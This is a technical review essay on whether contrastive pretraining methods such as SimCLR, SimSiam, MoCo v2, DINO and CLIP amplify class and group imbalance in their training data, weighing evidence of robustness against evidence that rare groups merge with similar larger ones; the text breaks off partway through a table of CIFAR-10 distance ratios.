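# Whether contrastive pretraining amplifies the imbalances in its data

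## Contrastive pretraining, imbalanced data and what counts as amplification

Contrastive pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled photographs or text. A program makes two altered copies of each example, and training makes the network's outputs for the two copies more similar. Most variants also make the outputs for different examples less similar. The vector that the trained network assigns to an input is called its representation, and people reuse these representations for other tasks, such as classifying medical scans. Contrastive pretraining is a form of self-supervised learning, which covers any training on a task made from unlabelled data. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) describes methods that compare altered copies as the dominant approach to self-supervised learning from images.

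Large unlabelled collections are rarely balanced, and the balance is hard to check without labels. Researchers disagree about how imbalance affects the representations. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022, first released in 2021) found that imbalance reduces accuracy less in self-supervised models than in supervised ones, which learn from labels. In *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive learning merges rare groups with similar, larger ones. For example, removing most of the automobile photographs from a dataset moves the representations of automobiles closer to those of trucks. Both findings can be right, because the two teams compare their models with different references, and what counts as amplification depends on the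 reference.

### How SimCLR, SimSiam and SimCSE work

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which people who study imbalance still use as a baseline. In each training step, the program draws a batch of N images and makes two random versions of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring, which gives 2N views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. The colour distortion is important because two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network could match them on colour alone and learn little else.

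An encoder, usually a standard image network called a ResNet, turns each view into a vector h. A small second network, the projection head, turns h into another vector z, and the loss applies to z. After training, Chen and colleagues throw the projection head away and keep h as the representation. For a positive pair i and j the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

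where sim is cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones, −1 for opposite ones) and τ is a setting called the temperature. The sum runs over every other view in the batch, including j. So the fraction is the positive partner's share of the total, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1.

For example, a batch of two photographs, one of an automobile and one of a truck, gives four views. In this example, τ is 0.5, and the first automobile view has a similarity of 0.8 with the second automobile view and 0.6 and 0.2 with the two truck views. Dividing each similarity by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95, 3.32 and 1.49, which add up to 9.76. The second automobile view's share is 4.95/9.76, about 0.51, and the loss is about 0.68. If training then lowers the similarities with the truck views to 0.1 and −0.3, the share rises to 0.74 and the loss falls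 to 0.31.

Negatives that already look like the automobile get most of the push, though. In the gradient that Chen and colleagues give for this loss, each negative counts in proportion to its own term in the sum. At the starting values, the truck view at 0.6 gets 69% of the push and the one at 0.2 gets 31%. A lower temperature makes the split much more uneven, and at 0.1 it would be 98% to 2%.

No class label appears in the formula, so a second photograph of an automobile is a negative, just as a photograph of a frog is. Class sizes affect the loss only through which images are in the batch. In a controlled experiment, Maity and colleagues kept only 1% of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images split evenly among ten classes. If that class is automobiles, 50 of them remain among 45,050 images, and a random batch of 512 contains 0.57 automobiles on average, against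 about 57 trucks. A truck therefore often has no automobile among its negatives, although an automobile always has many trucks among its own.

Larger batches only partly address class imbalance. Almpanakis and Kreshuk note that rare classes may supply only a few examples per batch, especially with high-resolution images and 3D scans, where limited memory keeps batches small. They distinguish this sampling problem from a second one, which is that even a calculation over the whole dataset would weight each class by its size.

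SimSiam drops the negatives altogether. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, only pull the two views of an image together. The obvious danger is that the network outputs the same vector for everything, which satisfies the objective perfectly and is useless. To avoid this they add a small prediction network on one side and a stopped gradient on the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_1, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_2, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1))$$

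D is the negative cosine similarity, z₁ and z₂ are the encoder's outputs for the two views, and p₁ and p₂ are the prediction network's outputs. Because the gradient is stopped, training treats z as a fixed target and adjusts the encoder only through p. A linear classifier on the representations reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but accuracy fell to chance (0.1%) when the gradient was not stopped. Chen and He proposed a hypothesis for why stopping the gradient works but did not prove it.

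Maity and colleagues call SimSiam contrastive, which is convenient but loose, since it never contrasts one image with another. The distinction between SimSiam and methods that use negatives matters for finding causes, because a fault that also appears in SimSiam cannot come only from pushing negatives apart. Liu and colleagues also used SimSiam, along with MoCo v2, a relative of SimCLR that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches.

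SimCSE applies SimCLR's loss to sentences. Sentences are hard to alter without damaging them, and Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, found that deleting a single word cut their score on a sentence-similarity benchmark from 82.5 to 75.9. They instead run the unaltered sentence through the network twice, using dropout to switch off a different random part of the network's internal values each time (about a tenth by default). The two slightly different outputs form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. When dropout switches off the same values in both passes, the score drops to 43.6. SimCSE also has a version trained on labelled sentence pairs, but Maity and colleagues used the unlabelled one.

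SimCSE also differs from the image methods in that Gao and colleagues start from BERT or RoBERTa, language models already pretrained on large amounts of text. A skew in SimCSE's representations could therefore predate the contrastive training, and one would have to measure the starting model to find out.

### Two places where imbalance can enter

To classify images with a learned representation, researchers usually use linear probing or fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on labelled examples. If that classifier can distinguish automobiles from trucks, the representation contains the difference in an easily usable form. Fine-tuning continues to train some or all of the encoder on labelled data. Liu and colleagues use linear probing to test a model on the kind of images it was trained on, and fine-tuning to test how well it transfers to other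 collections, such as images of bird species or aircraft.

Imbalance can enter through the unlabelled pretraining data, the labelled data, or both. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) calls the first "parameter imbalance" and the second "data imbalance", and reports that parameter imbalance matters more than data imbalance when people fine-tune a large pretrained model on imbalanced labels.

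An experiment that doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the classifier is hard to interpret. In *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset*, Hoang, Lee and Kang (2025) trained SimCLR on two subsets of CIFAR-10 with the same number of images. One was balanced. In the other, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Overall accuracy was 84.6% after balanced training and 75.3% after imbalanced training. On the rarest classes, it fell from 82.3% to 70.2%. The classifier may account for part of the drop, because Hoang and colleagues describe training it on long-tailed data too (data with a few common classes and many rare ones). The effect also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy was 48.4% after balanced training and 47.7% after imbalanced training, and accuracy on the common classes rose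 with imbalanced training.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in their linear-probe tests by always training the probe on balanced labels, so that only the pretraining data vary. This isolates the representation, but it assumes balanced labels that many users won't have.

The choice between probing and fine-tuning also matters, because only fine-tuning can repair the encoder. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained a model to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities' faces. They then fine-tuned it to recognise eleven other attributes, with 1,024 images for each. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned model was no more biased than models whose pretraining was less gendered. For the other four, which included earrings and bags under the eyes, some of the bias carried over. More data removed it. About 512 images were enough for earrings,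 and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) was more pessimistic, concluding that biases from pretraining tend to survive fine-tuning even when the new data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky, who retrained every layer, think the results probably differ because the earlier experiments froze layers. If so, a linear probe will show inherited harm near its worst, because it freezes the whole encoder. Linear probes are useful for finding harm in a representation, but they are a poor guide to how much of it would remain in a fully fine-tuned product.

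### Class imbalance, group imbalance and spurious correlation

Imbalance itself comes in several kinds, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a tidy way to separate them. They treat an input x as a set of core features, which determine its label y, plus attributes a, such as the background of a photograph or the gender of a person. A classifier's probability for a label then splits into three factors:

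$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Class imbalance distorts the last factor, P(y). For example, a classifier trained on 50 automobiles and 5,000 trucks will tend to predict "truck" whenever it is unsure.

Group imbalance, which Yang and colleagues call attribute imbalance, distorts the middle factor. Maity and colleagues trained SimCSE on about 400,000 online biographies, in which 85% of the surgeons are men. The "surgeon" category may have many examples overall, but female surgeons are scarce within it.

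Spurious correlation also distorts the middle factor, but in this case because an attribute that predicts the label in the training data later stops predicting it. The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds mostly on water. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show a land bird on land and only 56 show a water bird on land. A classifier can label most of these images correctly by using the background but fail on the 56 water birds on land.

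Group imbalance and spurious correlation are easy to confuse because they often occur together. If women were the subjects of 15% of the biographies in every occupation, the data would have group imbalance alone, since knowing someone's gender wouldn't help predict their job. If the share of women rose to half among dentists only, gender would help predict occupation, and a classifier that relied on it would tend to label female surgeons as dentists. Real datasets seldom have just one kind of problem, and Yang and colleagues list Waterbirds as having all three.

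The distinction between a class and a group is even less clear in contrastive pretraining, because the loss has no labels and so no P(y) to distort. Automobiles and female surgeons both enter training as rare kinds of input. This is the best reason to expect results about classes to carry over to people. But they may not, because an automobile differs from a truck throughout the image, while a female surgeon's biography may differ from a male colleague's in little more than its pronouns.

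### Representation harm and allocation harm

Writers on fairness distinguish harms of allocation from harms of representation. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces both terms to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocation harm happens when people in some group unfairly lose access to an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or a home. Representation harm, in the broad sense, happens when a system's output affects what people believe about a group, as when an image search for "doctor" returns more men than women. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) still uses both terms in much the same way.

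Research on contrastive learning uses a narrower sense of representation harm, which is the one that matters for the dispute. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) takes it from a 2017 talk by the researcher Kate Crawford. In this sense, the harm is in the vectors themselves, because a feature space may represent people differently before anyone has trained a model to make decisions. Maity and colleagues use this sense when they describe merging as a harm, since a rare group whose vectors move towards those of another group loses some of what distinguishes it.

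They measure allocation harm as classification errors on the rare group. This is a fairly loose proxy, because mistaking an automobile for a truck doesn't deprive anyone of anything. Other researchers would classify similar errors as representation harm. Wang and Russakovsky measured how much more often a classifier wrongly assigns an attribute to women than to men, and judged that such errors in tagging faces probably lead to representation harm. Because the terms are used differently, it helps to check what a paper measured. In the experiments on contrastive learning, "representation harm" generally means a change in the vectors and "allocation harm" means more classification errors.

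### Three meanings of "amplifies"

A model can be said to amplify an imbalance when a disparity in the model is larger than a reference, and people use at least three different references.

One baseline for measuring amplification is the training data. If women are 15% of the surgeons in a dataset and a model trained on it labels only 5% of the surgeons as women, the model has amplified the skew. This is probably what most people mean by amplification. The comparison works well for countable outputs but is awkward for representations, because counting people in the data doesn't give a number that can be compared with the distance between two vectors.

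The same training process can reproduce the imbalance in its data by one measure and amplify it by another. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this model, the strength with which neurons learn a feature is proportional to its frequency relative to the most common feature. A feature half as common is learned about half as strongly, which reproduces the imbalance without amplifying it. But the number of neurons that specialise in a single feature shrinks far faster as the frequencies move apart, because it depends exponentially on the square of their ratio.

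Another point of comparison is the same method pretrained on balanced data. Maity and colleagues divide the distance between two groups in a model trained on imbalanced data by the distance in a model trained on balanced data, so a result below 1 means that the groups have moved closer together. Hoang and colleagues make the same kind of comparison on CIFAR-10, using accuracy instead of distance. Such tests can show that imbalance does damage, but not that contrastive learning is especially prone to it, because ordinary supervised training also suffers badly on imbalanced data.

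The remaining reference is a supervised model trained on the same data, and "relative amplification" is a convenient name for the case where imbalance costs the self-supervised model more. Liu and colleagues test for this by working out what fraction of its accuracy each kind of model loses when the pretraining data become imbalanced while their number stays the same. They express imbalance as the size of the rarest class divided by that of the most common, and go down to 0.0025 on ImageNet. (Hoang and colleagues' figure of 100 is the same kind of ratio upside down, and would be 0.01 on this scale.)

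Some invented numbers show why the reference matters. Suppose a self-supervised model scores 80% after balanced pretraining and 76% after imbalanced pretraining, while a supervised model drops from 90% to 81%. The self-supervised model has lost 5% of its accuracy and the supervised one 10%. The self-supervised model amplifies by the standard of balanced pretraining, because imbalance has lowered its accuracy. But it shows no relative amplification, and if anything the reverse, because it lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the supervised model did, even though the supervised model is still more accurate.

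The question here is relative amplification, because anyone who pretrains on web data will get imbalance but can choose the training method. The two sides come closest to a real disagreement on this question, and neither of the papers that began the dispute settles it alone. The distance ratio that Maity and colleagues use compares one contrastive model with another, so it cannot show that supervised training would have kept the groups further apart. Liu and colleagues do compare contrastive with supervised training, but they measure accuracy, and a representation can lose part of the distance between two groups before a classifier starts to confuse them. Maity and colleagues accept the robustness result but object that contrastive pretraining still does harm, even if it does less than supervised learning.

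## The case that self-supervised pretraining tolerates imbalance better than supervised training

To test for relative amplification, Liu and colleagues pretrained self-supervised and supervised models on balanced and long-tailed datasets of the same size. Matching the sizes matters because deleting images from rare classes also shrinks the dataset, and a smaller dataset usually gives a worse representation even if it is balanced.

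### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, the most common class keeps its 5,000 images and the other classes shrink exponentially. The rarest class has 500 images in one version and 50 in the other, so the imbalance ratios are 0.1 and 0.01. The ImageNet versions are more imbalanced. One has 115,846 images, with 5 in its rarest class (a ratio of 0.004), and the other has 80,218 images, with 3 in its rarest class (0.0025). Liu and colleagues also cut each dataset to as little as an eighth of its size to check that the result didn't depend on the amount of data.

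On CIFAR-10 they compared SimSiam with supervised training, and on ImageNet they mainly used MoCo v2. After supervised pretraining they discarded the classifier and kept only the encoder. This helps supervised training in the comparison, since imbalance hurts a supervised classifier more than the features it relies on. They trained the linear probe on the full, balanced training set. They also fine-tuned the ImageNet encoders on four photo datasets, of birds, cars, aircraft and pets, and averaged the accuracy across the four.

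Their measure, the relative gap, is the fraction of accuracy that a method loses to imbalance:

$$\Delta(n, r) = \frac{A(n, 1) - A(n, r)}{A(n, 1)}$$

A(n, r) is the accuracy after pretraining on n images with an imbalance ratio of r, where r = 1 means balanced data. For example, in another version of CIFAR-10, five classes have 5,000 images each and the other five have 50. SimSiam scored 84.3% after pretraining on this version and 85.8% after balanced pretraining. The relative gap is (85.8 − 84.3)/85.8, or about 1.7%.

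The table below shows ImageNet accuracy (%) for models pretrained on balanced data, then for models pretrained on long-tailed data at a ratio of 0.004, with the relative gap in brackets. A negative gap means the long-tailed data gave the better model.

| Pretraining images | MoCo v2, linear probe | Supervised, linear probe | MoCo v2, fine-tuned | Supervised, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4 → 49.5 (1.8%) | 54.3 → 52.9 (2.6%) | 80.3 → 80.2 (0.1%) | 76.6 → 75.5 (1.4%) |
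| 87,000 | 43.5 → 43.2 (0.7%) | 51.6 → 49.6 (3.9%) | 79.8 → 80.1 (−0.4%) | 74.7 → 73.3 (1.9%) |
| 58,000 | 40.9 → 39.5 (3.4%) | 46.1 → 44.0 (4.6%) | 79.7 → 79.5 (0.3%) | 71.9 → 70.4 (2.1%) |
| 29,000 | 37.0 → 36.6 (1.1%) | 40.5 → 37.3 (7.9%) | 77.4 → 77.8 (−0.5%) | 67.4 → 65.8 (2.4%) |
| 14,000 | 30.8 → 30.5 (1.0%) | 26.3 → 24.9 (5.3%) | 77.0 → 77.3 (−0.4%) | 59.1 → 57.8 (2.2%) |

Supervised training has the larger gap in all ten comparisons. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the encoders to detect objects in photographs. SimSiam's fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet never fell by more than 0.5 points at this ratio.

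The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because ten results go in the same direction. With 116,000 images and a linear probe, MoCo v2 lost 0.9 points and the supervised model lost 1.4. That half-point difference could easily be chance, and Liu and colleagues didn't report how much the ImageNet probe results vary because their computing resources were limited.

A self-supervised model can have the smaller gap and still be less accurate. In the probe tests, the supervised model pretrained on long-tailed data beat MoCo v2 pretrained on balanced data at every size except the smallest. After fine-tuning, MoCo v2 was ahead at every size.

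Part of the fine-tuning result may have a simpler explanation. When the balanced pretraining data was cut from 116,000 images to 14,000, the supervised model lost 23% of its fine-tuned accuracy, but MoCo v2 lost only 4%. If the number of pretraining images hardly affects MoCo v2's accuracy after fine-tuning, it isn't surprising that their division between classes hardly affects it either. The linear probe is a better test in this respect, because with the same cut MoCo v2 lost 39% of its accuracy there and the supervised model lost 52%.

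### Features that the labels do not require

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the features each kind of training rewards. Supervised training rewards only features that help predict the labels, and most of the labels belong to common classes. Self-supervised training rewards almost any feature that helps match two views of the same image, including features the labels don't require, some of which may help with rare classes. For example, a supervised network might separate trucks from frogs by their backgrounds alone. Matching two crops of the same truck also rewards learning about wheels and windows, which would help with the few automobiles in the data.

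Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a toy problem with three classes. Each input x is a vector with d dimensions, and two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, carry all the useful information:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{class 1 (common):}\quad & x = e_1 - q\tau e_2 + \rho\xi \\
\text{class 2 (common):}\quad & x = -e_1 - q\tau e_2 + \rho\xi \\
\text{class 3 (rare):}\quad & x = e_2 + \rho\xi
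\end{aligned}
$$

Here q is 0 or 1 with equal probability, ξ is random noise in every dimension, and τ and ρ control the sizes of the e₂ feature and the noise. The e₁ direction separates the two common classes. Examples in both classes also vary a lot along e₂, which identifies the rare class but doesn't help to distinguish the common ones.

The theorem sets τ to d^{1/5} and ρ to d^{−1/5}, and allows at most d^{1/5} rare examples. If d is 100,000, then τ is 10, ρ is 0.1 and there are at most 10 rare examples.

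The supervised model in the theorem is the one with the smallest weights that classifies every training example by a fixed margin. It could recognise the rare class using e₂, which would take a weight vector with a squared length of roughly 1. However, each rare example has its own noise, and in 100,000 dimensions the ten noise patterns hardly overlap. Adding them up and rescaling gives a weight vector with a squared length of only about 0.01 that also picks out the ten training examples. The smallest-weights solution therefore memorises the noise and barely uses e₂, so it is useless for recognising new examples of the rare class.

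The self-supervised model is a single matrix W. Its objective rewards agreement between the outputs for two noisy copies of an input, with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_W \; -\mathbb{E}\left[(W(x+\xi))^\top (W(x+\xi'))\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W^\top W\rVert_F^2$$

In this formula, ξ and ξ′ are the separate noise terms added to the two copies. The best W keeps the directions in which the data have the largest average squared values. With d at 100,000, this average is about 50 along e₂, about 1 along e₁ and about 0.01 in every other direction, so the model keeps e₂ even though it is trained without labels. In general, the supervised features' total squared overlap with e₂ is at most of order d^{−1/10}, so it approaches zero as d grows. The self-supervised features keep all of e₂ except a part of order at most d^{−1/5}.

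Liu and colleagues then recreated the situation with real photographs by joining halves of CIFAR-10 images. In the five common classes, which have 5,000 images each, the left half shows an object of the labelled class and the right half comes from a random CIFAR-10 image. The five rare classes have only 10 images each, with a blank left half and the object on the right. Learning features from the right half therefore doesn't help a supervised network predict the labels of the common classes, but the rare classes can be recognized only from that half.

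They pretrained SimCLR and a supervised network on these images, froze both encoders, and trained linear classifiers on 25,000 balanced examples of the five rare classes. SimCLR reached 70.1% accuracy on the rare classes and the supervised network reached 44.3%. A supervised network pretrained on the 50 rare images alone reached 36.5%, about the same as an encoder with random weights. Compared with that baseline, adding the common images raised accuracy by about 8 points with supervised pretraining and about 34 points with SimCLR. Consistent with this, maps of the pixels that most influenced the features showed that the supervised network relied mostly on the left half of the image, while SimCLR used both halves.

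However, if the random right halves came evenly from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 12,500 of the 25,000 common images contain half of a picture from a rare class, so those classes are rare only in the labels. The experiment is good evidence that self-supervised training picks up content the labels don't describe, but weaker evidence about groups that seldom appear in the images at all.

### When the distinguishing feature is faint

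The toy theorem has a similar limitation. The e₂ feature appears throughout the common classes, and it has the largest variance in the data by construction. The result depends on both conditions, and a real group may fail either one.

If W can keep only m directions, and the data vary more along m others than along the one that distinguishes a rare group, the best W drops the distinguishing feature. Even if W keeps the feature, it may make it small. Under the same objective, the best W multiplies each direction it keeps by the square root of the average squared value along it, so it multiplies e₂ by about 7 when that value is 50. If the value were 0.04, which is still four times the noise, it would multiply e₂ by only 0.2. A linear probe with plenty of labels could scale the feature back up and classify the rare group correctly, but the distance between the groups' vectors would be small.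 Real networks are not linear, so this is only a prediction from the toy model, but it shows how good probe accuracy and merging could occur together.

The female surgeons in Maity and colleagues' biographies are a plausible example. Many biographies in other occupations are about women, so female pronouns are not rare in the training data. But pronouns may account for much less variation than the person's specialty, employer or training. In that case the theorem gives no reason to expect the representation to keep female and male surgeons far apart.

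An average can also hide large losses in some classes. ImageNet's test set weights its 1,000 classes equally, so MoCo v2's drop of 0.9 points could mean a drop of 0.9 points in every class, or a drop of 9 points in 100 classes and no change in the rest. Some classes may improve, because when the total number of training images is fixed, common classes gain the images that rare classes lose.

Imbalance affected classes very unevenly in Hoang and colleagues' SimCLR results. On CIFAR-10, the rare classes lost 12.1 points and the common ones only 3.0. On CIFAR-100, where overall accuracy barely changed, classes of medium frequency still had a relative gap of 6.4%. Liu and colleagues also saw signs of uneven treatment. When they pretrained SimSiam on CIFAR-10 with five rare classes, its pretraining loss was higher on new images than on training images by 0.081 for the rare classes and 0.035 for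 the common ones. After balanced pretraining, the figures were 0.037 and 0.038. The model evidently overfitted the rare examples more, so Liu and colleagues designed a regulariser that acts more strongly on them.

The balanced probe probably makes an even bigger difference. On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 0.01, SimSiam's overall relative gap in Liu and colleagues' experiments was only 0.7% (82.0% to 81.4%). SimCLR's gap in Hoang and colleagues' experiments was 11.0% at the same ratio. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in method and training as well as in the classifier's labels.

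The ImageNet probe is especially generous because it uses all 1.28 million labelled images, about eleven times as many as the largest pretraining set. A class with 5 images in pretraining gets roughly 1,300 labelled images for the probe. Anyone who had that many images of a rare class could add them to the pretraining data.

*Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* (2023) gives a geometric reason for concern. Contrastive learning tends to spread images evenly through the representation space, so each class takes up room in proportion to its number of images. A class with 50 of 12,406 images would get about 0.4% of the space, compared with 10% if ten classes shared it equally. This doesn't contradict the robustness result, since a linear classifier may be able to separate a small region from its neighbours.

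The classes in these experiments are all types of objects, animals or vehicles, and Liu and colleagues left text for later research. Their evidence therefore applies most directly to Maity and colleagues' automobiles and trucks, and only by analogy to the biographies.

### Other comparisons with supervised training

Kang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Balanced Feature Spaces for Representation Learning*, also compared contrastive and supervised learning on datasets that ranged from balanced to long-tailed. They report that contrastive learning produces more balanced features, meaning that a linear classifier can separate the classes about equally well, while supervised learning separates classes more sharply. Balanced features generalised better in their experiments, and they designed a training method to combine balance with sharp separation. Their focus on balance between classes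 complements Liu and colleagues' averages.

Yang and Xu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning*, wanted to improve classifiers trained on imbalanced labels without using extra data. They pretrained a network on the same images without the labels, then trained it on the imbalanced labels as usual. This pretraining consistently improved the classifier, including when they combined it with methods designed for imbalanced data. Hoang and colleagues note that the pretraining tasks were MoCo and predicting how far an image has been rotated, so the benefit isn't unique to contrastive learning.

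Yang and Xu also offer a theoretical argument. They consider two classes centred on the same point, one with more than three times the variance of the other. A linear classifier on the raw inputs always makes a substantial number of mistakes, but distance from the centre separates the classes easily. With 100 dimensions and variances of 1 and 4, the squared distances are typically near 100 and 400, with little overlap. Given an informative feature like this, the error becomes exponentially small with high probability, although that probability depends on the imbalance. But the theorem assumes a good representation learned without labels, and does not establish whether self-supervised training on imbalanced data would find one.

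In a similar test on long-tailed ImageNet, Liu and colleagues pretrained with MoCo v2, fine-tuned on the imbalanced labels, and then retrained the classifier while drawing rare classes more often. This reached 55.0%, compared with 49.3% for ordinary supervised training. Retraining the classifier the same way raised supervised training to 52.0%, so the fairer estimate of the advantage from self-supervised pretraining is about 3 points. This test is more realistic than the balanced probe because all of its labels come from the long-tailed data.

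### Masked image modelling and DINO

There is less evidence on how the many self-supervised methods besides SimSiam and MoCo v2 handle imbalance. Masked image modelling, for example, trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels, while data2vec predicts internal features. Neither needs to compare different images in a batch.

In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) argue that imbalanced data can harm some self-supervised methods. SimCLR and several similar methods spread out the vectors in each batch so that images don't all get the same vector. Assran and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this resembles K-means clustering, which works best when the clusters are about the same size. If one class dominates a batch, such a method may learn features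 that split that class into equal parts and neglect the features that separate it from other classes.

To test this, they pretrained on ImageNet with either ordinary batches, which drew equally from 960 classes, or imbalanced ones. The imbalanced batches drew from only 8 classes for SimCLR, and from 2 for VICReg and MSN, two other methods that spread vectors out. Each image was still equally likely to appear over the whole of training. With imbalanced batches, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 for VICReg and MSN, but by 0.8 for data2vec and 0.1 for MAE. Accuracy at estimating depth barely changed for any method, so the damage was mainly to features that identify what an image shows.

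This is good evidence that the contents of a batch matter, but these batches are far more extreme than most real ones. A batch of 256 images from the long-tailed ImageNet still contains many classes, which may be why Liu and colleagues found such small losses. Assran and colleagues also kept the dataset itself nearly balanced and didn't include a supervised model in the comparison. Their results suggest that masked image modelling would tolerate a long-tailed dataset well, but they didn't test it on one.

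DINO trains one copy of a network to match how another copy scores an image's similarity to a set of learned reference vectors, called prototypes. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published DINO model's 60,000 prototypes were near-duplicates and only 908 were distinct. Such duplication leaves a model with fewer ways to tell images apart, and earlier research had linked it to worse performance on long-tailed data.

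Arteaga and colleagues also pretrained DINO on iNaturalist 2018, a naturally long-tailed collection of about 430,000 images of 8,142 species. Accuracy was 55.2% on species with more than 100 training images and 41.9% on those with 20 or fewer. CARP, another method that uses prototypes, had almost the same gap (56.0% and 42.5%). Recent methods therefore still do worse on rare classes, but these results don't show why. Rare species may be harder to identify. Because the study did not compare DINO or CARP with a supervised model or with the same methods pretrained on balanced data, the 13-point gap is not evidence that self-supervised pretraining amplifies imbalance more or less than supervised training does.

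### CLIP on long-tailed web data

CLIP is a contrastive method that learns from images and their captions. It treats an image and its caption as a positive pair and the other captions in the batch as negatives. Captions are a form of supervision, so CLIP isn't strictly self-supervised, but it is relevant here because it applies a contrastive loss to very imbalanced web data.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, measured how closely a model's accuracy on each ImageNet class follows the number of training images of that class. The correlation was weaker for CLIP than for supervised models, and it weakened further as the training data grew. They then trained both kinds of model on the same set of about 450,000 captioned ImageNet images to find out why.

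More descriptive captions helped, but even when every caption was a template built around the class name, CLIP's predictions depended less on class frequency than a supervised model's did. The remaining difference was in the task, since an ordinary supervised classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, while a CLIP batch of 1,024 images contains only about 600. When Wen and colleagues made a supervised model choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, it became about as robust as CLIP with template captions. They think this works because many of the common classes are absent whenever a rare example comes up and so can't dominate it.

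SimCLR's batches contain only some of the classes too, so it may benefit in a similar way. But SimSiam, which has no negatives, also had small gaps in Liu and colleagues' tests, so these methods are probably robust for more than one reason.

Wen and colleagues also found a limit to CLIP's robustness. When they cut some classes to a single image or removed them completely, then trained CLIP from scratch on the 450,000 images, it failed on those classes as well, so a contrastive loss alone is not enough. CLIP did much better with a text encoder already trained on a far larger collection. This fits the explanation from the toy theorem, since in both cases the useful information about a rare class comes from somewhere other than its own few examples.

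DINO was less robust than CLIP. When Wen and colleagues pretrained it on imbalanced web images instead of ImageNet, its accuracy dropped on 11 of 12 transfer datasets. Using a random subset of the prototypes at each step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Web images also differ from ImageNet in ways other than balance, so imbalance may not explain the entire drop, but this recovery suggests that it explains some of it.

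CLIP still makes many more mistakes on some classes than on others. For models trained on at least 400 million image–caption pairs, Wen and colleagues found that the classes with the most errors were well separated from most other classes but too close to a few very similar ones. Class frequency was only weakly related to the errors, so imbalance is probably not the main cause. But merging would also produce confusion between close neighbours, and a model's average accuracy can stay high despite that confusion.

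## The case that contrastive training merges small groups with similar larger ones

Maity and colleagues looked for merging directly by measuring the distances between groups. They ran one experiment on images, in which they made one class rare on purpose, and another on biographies that were already imbalanced. The image experiment is much stronger because it includes a model trained on balanced data.

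### Automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10

Maity and colleagues trained SimCLR with a ResNet-34 encoder on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained it with the same settings on versions in which one class kept only 50 of its 5,000 images. They did this for each class and repeated the experiment ten times.

To find out whether a rare class l had moved towards another class m, they calculated what one can call the representation harm ratio:

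$$\mathrm{RH}(l, m) = \frac{D_{\text{rare}}(l, m)}{D_{\text{balanced}}(l, m)}, \qquad D(l, m) = \frac{1}{n_l n_m} \sum_{i, j} \left\{1 - \cos\big(f(x_{l,i}), f(x_{m,j})\big)\right\}$$

Here f is the encoder, and D is the average cosine distance over every pair of one image from class l and one from class m. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller value means two vectors are more alike. The numerator uses the model trained with class l made rare, and the denominator uses the model trained on balanced data. If the average distance between automobiles and trucks were 0.50 after balanced training and 0.39 after training with most of the automobile images removed, the ratio would be 0.39/0.50, or 0.78.

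That is the ratio they found for automobiles and trucks. The table below gives the ratios for six of the ten classes, from slides that Maity and colleagues presented in 2024. Each row shows the ratios when that row's class was rare. Where the row and column are the same class, the entry compares distances between images of that class.

| Rare class | Airplane | Ship | Automobile | Truck | Deer | Horse |
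|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Ship | 0.89 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Automobile | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
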